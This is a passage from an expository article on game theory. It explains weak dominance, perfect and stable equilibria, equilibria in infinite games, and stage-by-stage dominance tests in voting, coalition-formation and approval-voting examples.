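| Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| In, then U | 0, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| In, then D | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | −2, 1 |

Working backwards, player 2 prefers Y to X, since Y gives 1 instead of 0. Player 1 therefore prefers U to D, player 2 prefers R to L, and player 1 chooses Out to avoid −1. There are no ties, so this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

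Weak dominance removes "In, then U", which is never better than Out, and "R, then X", which is never better than "R, then Y". The undominated equilibria form two segments:

- Player 1 chooses Out, and player 2 uses any mixture of L and "R, then Y".
- Player 2 chooses L, and player 1 uses any mixture of Out and "In, then D".

The segments meet at (Out, L), so they form a single component. Because this is the only component of undominated equilibria, it is also the only stable set. On the second segment, player 1 gets 0, but player 2 can get anything from 0 to 2, depending on how often player 1 plays In.

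Player 2's choice of L conflicts with backward induction, but it makes sense as a response to In. If player 1 planned U, there would be no reason to go In, because Out is never worse. Player 2 can therefore take In as a sign that player 1 plans D in the hope of getting 3. If player 2 expects D, L has a payoff of 2 and "R, then Y" has a payoff of only 1. Backward induction instead assumes that player 1 will choose U because it is the better choice at that point.

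The tie between Out and L keeps both possibilities in the same component. If player 1's payoff from Out were slightly more than 0, player 1 would choose Out in every equilibrium. Govindan and Wilson note that in games of perfect information with generic payoffs, the backward induction outcome is the only stable one.

### Games with infinitely many strategies

Every finite game has an undominated equilibrium, but some infinite games do not. In part of an example from *On Equilibrium Refinement for Discontinuous Games* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2011), two players each choose a number from 0 to 1/2. A player who chooses *x* against *y* gets *x* if *x* is at most *y*/2, and *y*(1 − *x*)/(2 − *y*) otherwise.

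If *y* is positive, the payoff rises until *x* = *y*/2 and then falls, so each player wants to choose half the other's number. Both can do this only by choosing 0, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose 0. But 0 always pays 0, while any positive number pays more whenever the other player's number is positive. Both players therefore use a weakly dominated strategy in the only equilibrium.

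Restricting the players to a finite list of numbers restores an undominated equilibrium. If they can choose only 0, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/2ⁿ, both choose 1/2ⁿ in the only undominated equilibrium. As *n* grows, these equilibria approach (0, 0), but neither player chooses 0 in any of them.

Theorists therefore often use a weaker condition, limit admissibility, which allows a dominated strategy if undominated ones come arbitrarily close to it. According to Carbonell-Nicolau, Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe proved that perfect equilibria satisfy this condition when payoffs are continuous and strategy sets are compact (roughly, bounded and including their limits).

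The condition can fail when payoffs are discontinuous. Carbonell-Nicolau shows that stable sets can then include equilibria in which a player chooses a strategy whose neighbors are all dominated. Perfection and stability can even include dominated equilibria and exclude undominated ones in the same game. A stronger refinement therefore does not necessarily exclude weakly dominated strategies in infinite games.

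Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, instead change what counts as a mixed strategy. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, so the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Khan and colleagues require this only for finite lists. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium, whatever the number of players and strategies.

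They also prove that some of these equilibria are limits of equilibria in finite versions of the game, where the players use only strategies that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. These limits assign zero probability to strategies that the same procedure deletes in the infinite game.

In the game of choosing half the other player's number, the equilibria at 1/2ⁿ can lead to a lottery that gives probability 1 to the numbers between 0 and any positive bound, but probability 0 to 0 itself. No ordinary lottery can do this, because no positive number lies below every positive bound. The new kind of lottery preserves the fact that players choose a positive number in every finite version of the game.

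Nobody could draw a number from such a lottery, so it is best read as a description of finite games whose choices are very closely spaced. If the smallest positive choice is a millionth, for example, the useful prediction is that players choose a millionth. Taking the ordinary limit would instead give 0, the only choice that can never earn them anything.

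## Voting in several rounds

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2009), in *Equilibria Refinement in Dynamic Voting Games*, start with an election in which three voters all prefer *a* to *b* but can still all vote for *b* in equilibrium. Weak dominance removes this equilibrium because voting for *a* helps a voter when the other two split their votes and never does harm.

They then add an earlier round that requires unanimity. If all three voters agree, their choice wins immediately. Otherwise a majority vote follows, and the delay lowers each voter's payoff by *d*. Let *a* be worth 1 to each voter and *b* be worth 0.

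Everyone voting for *b* in both rounds is still an equilibrium, and even a subgame perfect one. A voter who voted for *a* in the first round would only delay the choice of *b*, and get −*d* instead of 0. Voting for *b* in the first round is therefore no longer weakly dominated, since it is the best reply to two people who will vote for *b* in both rounds. Only the plan to vote for *b* in the second round is still dominated.

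Deleting dominated strategies once therefore leaves each voter free to start with either *a* or *b*, but every voter votes for *a* if there is a second round. All three could still start with *b*, so *b* remains a possible outcome.

Acemoglu and his co-authors conclude that neither undominated strategies nor trembling-hand perfection (Selten's perfect equilibrium) would help here. That is too strong if *d* is below 1. Suppose all three voters plan to vote for *b* in the first round and for *a* in any second round. A voter who switches to *a* in the first round forces a second round, which *a* wins, and so gets 1 − *d* instead of 0. So no undominated equilibrium has the outcome *b*. Trembling-hand perfection also rules out this outcome, because the possibility of small mistakes also leads everyone to vote for *a* in the second round.

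Weak dominance still leaves a smaller problem. Suppose one person votes for *a* in the first round and two vote for *b*, and then all three vote for *a*. Neither of the two who first voted for *b* can prevent the delay alone, because the other two voters would still disagree. The third could prevent it by joining them, but then *b* would win. This equilibrium is undominated, yet all three suffer a pointless delay.

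### Working back from the last vote

The sequentially weakly undominated equilibrium of Acemoglu and colleagues applies weak dominance to one stage at a time:

1. Start with the last stage. After every possible history, the players' choices must form a Nash equilibrium in which nobody makes a weakly dominated choice.
2. Move back one stage and hold all later play fixed. Each combination of current choices now leads to known payoffs, so the stage is a game with a single round of moves.
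3. Require an equilibrium without weakly dominated choices in that game too, and continue back to the start.

The same economists had earlier defined the sequentially weakly dominant equilibrium, which meets a stronger condition. At every stage, each player's choice must be weakly dominant, given the later play.

In the two-round game, *a* is the weakly dominant choice in the second round. With that result fixed, a voter's payoffs in the first round are:

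| The other two vote | Vote for *a* | Vote for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| both for *a* | 1 | 1 − *d* |
| one for each | 1 − *d* | 1 − *d* |
| both for *b* | 1 − *d* | 0 |

If *d* is below 1, *a* is weakly dominant in this round as well, so everyone votes for *a* immediately, which removes the pointless delay. If *d* is above 1, *b* is the better vote when both others choose *b*, because the loss from waiting exceeds the value of *a*. Unanimous support for *b* then passes the weaker test, and no sequentially weakly dominant equilibrium exists.

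A different pair of votes shows more clearly what the stage-by-stage test adds. Suppose three voters all rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* last. They vote on whether to adopt *b*. If a majority says no, they vote again to choose between *a* and *c*.

All three might vote to adopt *b* and plan to choose *a* over *c* in a second vote. This is a subgame perfect equilibrium, since no single vote changes the first result. The strategies are also undominated in the whole game, because adopting *b* is the best choice for a voter who could decide the first vote and thinks the other two would foolishly pick *c* in the second. The stage-by-stage test, however, fixes *a* as the winner of the second vote, so the first becomes a choice between *b* and *a*, and voting to adopt *b* is weakly dominated.

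### Sophisticated voting

Robin Farquharson, in a book completed in 1958 and published in 1969, used repeated deletion of dominated strategies to analyse elections and called the result sophisticated voting. In 1979 Hervé Moulin studied "dominance solvable" voting schemes. Hummel (2005), in *Iterative Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Binary Voting Agendas*, notes that different orders of deletion can lead to different outcomes even in finite games of perfect information. Working backwards stage by stage determines the order of deletion.

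Sophisticated voters may vote against the option that contains their favourite. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Majorities then prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. The voters decide whether to adopt one alternative and, if they reject it, choose between the other two.

| First proposal | Winner if it fails | Final result |
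|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *a* |
| *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | *a* | *c* |

When *a* comes first, the third voter's favourite, *c*, is still available if the proposal fails. But *c* would lose to *b*, which this voter likes least, so the third voter supports *a*. In this example, whoever sets the agenda can obtain any result.

Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, proves that if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between alternatives, replacing each later vote with its majority winner gives the sophisticated outcome. His definition is slightly too weak for this result. It requires a subgame perfect equilibrium in which no voter's strategy is weakly dominated in any subgame. Read literally, this definition allows all three voters to adopt *b* in the previous example, but his proof uses the stage-by-stage test, which gives *a*.

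### When mistakes depend on the vote

Small mistakes would also have solved the problem in the example with *b* adopted first, but they do not always do so. In a game from Acemoglu and colleagues, three players always receive the same payoff. Players 1 and 2 vote simultaneously on a reform. If both vote Yes, it passes and everyone gets 7. Otherwise it fails, and player 3 chooses either Good, which gives everyone 5, or Bad, which gives everyone 0.

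The strategies in which players 1 and 2 vote No and player 3 plans to choose Good after any vote form a perfect equilibrium. Suppose player 3 mistakenly chooses Bad with probability 1/100 after two No votes and 1/10 after a split vote, and each voter mistakenly votes Yes with probability 1/1,000. Player 1 then expects about 4.95 from No and 4.50 from Yes. No remains better as all the probabilities shrink, provided that player 3's mistakes remain much more likely after a split vote than after two No votes, and mistaken Yes votes remain rarer than either. Each player moves at most once, so the equilibrium is also quasi-perfect and therefore undominated.

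The stage-by-stage test removes this equilibrium. Once player 3's choice of Good is fixed, a voter who says No always gets 5, while a voter who says Yes gets 7 if the other voter also says Yes and 5 otherwise.

But a change in the payoffs produces a bad equilibrium that passes the test. Let player 3 always get 0. Players 1 and 2 now get 2 from the reform, 1 from Good and 0 from Bad. Player 3 is indifferent and may plan Good after two No votes and Bad after a split vote. The first stage then gives players 1 and 2 these payoffs:

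| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 1 |

In this table, both players voting No is an equilibrium, and No is not dominated. Each voter gets only 1 because player 3 arbitrarily treats two kinds of failed vote differently. If player 2 could see player 1's vote before choosing, player 1 would vote Yes, player 2 would do the same, and both would get 2.

To deal with such cases, Acemoglu and colleagues define Markov trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which adds to extensive-form perfection the condition that a player's behaviour, including mistakes, must be the same after any two histories that leave the player with the same ranking of what to do next. Player 3 must therefore choose Good with the same probability *g* after every failed vote. If player 2 says No, player 1 gets a payoff of *g* from either vote, but if player 2 says Yes, player 1 gets 2 by saying Yes and only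 *g* by saying No. Since player 2 says Yes at least by mistake, player 1 strictly prefers Yes, and so does player 2.

### What the theorems cover

The main theorems concern agenda-setting games. Each stage of such a game is a move by one player, a move by chance, or a vote between two options. Changing a vote from no to yes can never make the "yes" result less likely, and the game after the vote depends only on which result won. The two-round game at the start of this section is not an agenda-setting game, because its first round has three possible results: *a* wins, *b* wins, or no decision.

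Every finite agenda-setting game has a Markov trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in which no player randomises. All such equilibria pass both stage-by-stage tests, so every one of these games has at least one equilibrium that passes both.

The two tests are equivalent in agenda-setting games if later play depends only on the result of each vote. A voter then compares only two consequences, and voting for the better one is weakly dominant. In the last example, voting No passed the weaker test because Player 3's arbitrary plan breaks this condition. Voting No fails the stronger test because voting Yes is better against a Yes vote.

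Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that the Markov equilibrium payoffs are the same whether people vote simultaneously or one after another. If every player is indifferent between two endpoints whenever one player is, as in Marx and Swinkels's condition, all Markov equilibria give the same payoffs, which are also the subgame perfect payoffs when people vote one at a time. With chance moves, the condition has to cover lotteries as well as endpoints. Otherwise one player could be indifferent between a certain payoff of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 while another player preferred one of them.

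### Forming a ruling coalition

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, developed the stronger test to study a group in which members can vote to expel each other. Each person has a fixed amount of power, and the final members share a prize in proportion to their power. In the majority version, the game works as follows:

1. Chance picks a member of the current group, who proposes a coalition.
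2. The people in the proposed coalition vote. The proposal passes if those in favour hold more than half the current group's power.
3. If a smaller coalition wins, everyone outside it is out for good, each remaining member pays a tiny cost, and the process starts again.
4. If the proposal fails, someone who has not yet made a proposal in this group gets a turn. The game ends when the group votes to keep all its members or everyone has made a failed proposal.

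Suppose A, B, C and D have powers 3, 4, 5 and 10. A, B and C together hold 12 of the 22 units of power, enough to expel D. Yet there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which everyone votes against every proposal and D stays, because no player can pass a proposal by changing only their own vote.

Weak dominance over the whole game does not rule out votes against forming the coalition of A, B and C. A might vote against it for fear that B and C would then expel A. Expelling A would be foolish of B, since C could expel B next, but the test has to allow for it. B and C can have similar fears.

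The stage-by-stage test rules them out:

- In a group of two with unequal power, the stronger member expels the weaker one.
- In the group of A, B and C, any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be expelled next and so votes no. Nobody has more than half the power alone, so this group is stable.
- In any group of three that includes D, D has more than half the power and expels the other two.
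- A, B and C therefore agree to expel D. If the last proposal in the original group is to do so, A gets 1/4 of the prize, minus the tiny cost, if it passes, and 3/22 if it fails. Voting yes is weakly dominant for A, and likewise for B and C.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a sequentially weakly dominant equilibrium always exists in this game. If no two coalitions have equal power, every such equilibrium leads to the same ruling coalition, after at most one round of expulsions. If some coalitions have equal power, different equilibria can lead to different ruling coalitions. For example, if three people have equal power, any two of them can form a stable coalition, because neither can expel the other.

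The tiny cost also affects the result. With the cost and powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the unique result is that the weakest player, A, is out and the other three rule. Without the cost, A gets nothing either from this result or from being persuaded by D to help expel B and C and then being expelled by D. Helping D is therefore weakly dominant for A. In one such equilibrium, D rules alone if chance lets A or D make the first proposal. The cost removes this equilibrium because A would have to incur it to help D.

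*Political Economy Lectures 4 and 5* (Acemoglu, 2026) presents a version of the model as a special case of a more general theory.

### Limits of the stage-by-stage tests

Holding later play fixed also removes good reasons for caution. In the tie game, the weakly dominated move Ask passes both tests because it ties with Take once we fix player 2's choice of Right. Markov trembling-hand perfection keeps only Take. If a third person's payoff depended on whether player 1 chose Ask or Take, it could differ between the equilibria that pass the two tests.

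The tests also assume that everyone knows what happened in earlier stages. Agenda-setting games meet this assumption because the only moves that players cannot see are votes in the current stage. The assumption excludes poker and the game with T, M and B. If a player does not know the history, one must specify the player's beliefs to say which later payoffs to hold fixed.

A further problem is that some games have no last round from which to start working backwards. Osborne considers a group that divides one unit of a good. Chance picks a proposer, a majority can accept the proposal, and after a rejection a new round begins. Even if each vote must be undominated given the later play, every division of the good is an equilibrium outcome when there are five or more sufficiently patient players, including the division that gives everything to player 1.

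For example, suppose there are five players, and player 2 proposes equal shares of 1/5 when the others expect that division. Three other players reject the proposal and agree to take 1/3 each in the next round, leaving player 2 with nothing. This is better for them if a payoff one round later is worth at least 3/5 of the same payoff now. The hardest proposal to defeat gives 1/4 to everyone except player 2, and the three players will reject it only if that fraction is at least 3/4. Anyone who proposes a different division in the next round faces the same punishment.

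Each vote is sensible given what will follow, but the test barely restricts what that can be. Osborne reports that the outcome becomes unique if the players' behaviour cannot depend on earlier rounds.

### Choosing among several candidates

Weak dominance may rule out few choices even in a single vote if there are more than two possible results. Under plurality rule, each person votes for one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Osborne shows that with at least four voters and three candidates, the only dominated choices for someone with a strict ranking are abstaining and voting for their least-liked candidate. A vote for any other candidate is best if that candidate is in a close race with the least-liked one.

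Suppose seven people must vote for one of three candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 2 | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| 2 | *c*, *a*, *b* |

Five of the seven voters prefer *a* to *b*, and five prefer *a* to *c*. But if the first five all vote for *b* and the other two vote for *c*, no single vote can change the result, and nobody votes for their least-liked candidate. These votes form an undominated equilibrium in which *b* wins. The equilibrium is also perfect if people are much more likely to vote for *c* by mistake than for *a*, because a close race would then most likely be between *b* and *c*.

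Repeated deletion rules it out. After one round, only two people can still vote for *c*, so *c* cannot win. The contest is then between *a* and *b*, everyone votes for the one they prefer, and *a* wins by five votes to two. According to Osborne, this procedure always leaves a single combination of votes if there are three candidates and at least four voters with strict rankings, nobody can abstain, and more than two-thirds of the voters rank the same candidate last.

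De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2005), in *Approval Voting*, show that the same conflict arises when people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The candidate with the most approvals wins, and a lottery settles ties. Their example has six voters and three candidates, here called X, Y and Z, with these payoffs:

| Voters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
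| 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

An undominated vote here always includes the voter's favourite and never the least-liked candidate. In one equilibrium, voters 1 and 2 approve only X, voters 3 and 4 approve both Y and Z, and voters 5 and 6 approve only Z, so Z wins with four approvals.

This equilibrium is perfect if the most likely mistake is for voter 5 or 6 to approve X instead of Z. X and Z would then tie with three approvals each. If voter 3 had not approved Z, X would have won, which is the worst result for voter 3. If voter 1 had also approved Y, all three candidates would have tied, lowering voter 1's expected payoff from 3/2 to 4/3.

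But X is the least-liked candidate of voters 5 and 6, so approving X is dominated for them. Once we delete dominated votes, X can get only two approvals, and voters 3 and 4 no longer need to approve Z to stop X. For them, approving only Y now weakly dominates approving both Y and Z. For example, if the other voters give Y one approval and X and Z two each, approving only Y creates a three-way tie, worth 4/3 to the voter, while approving both elects Z, worth 1. Similarly, voters 5 and 6 approve only Z, and voters 1 and 2 then approve only X, so the outcome is a three-way tie.

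Repeated deletion does not always favour the candidate who would win every two-way contest. In another example from De Sinopoli and colleagues, three voters each have a different favourite, worth 10 to them. A fourth candidate, W, is everyone's second choice, worth 3. Each voter values one of the remaining two candidates at 1 and the other at 0.

W would beat any other candidate by two votes to one, and is elected in an undominated equilibrium where each voter approves both W and their favourite. But repeated deletion leaves each voter approving only their favourite, so W gets no approvals. Each voter expects 11/3 from the resulting three-way tie and would get only 3 from W, so W's loss need not be a failure of the method.
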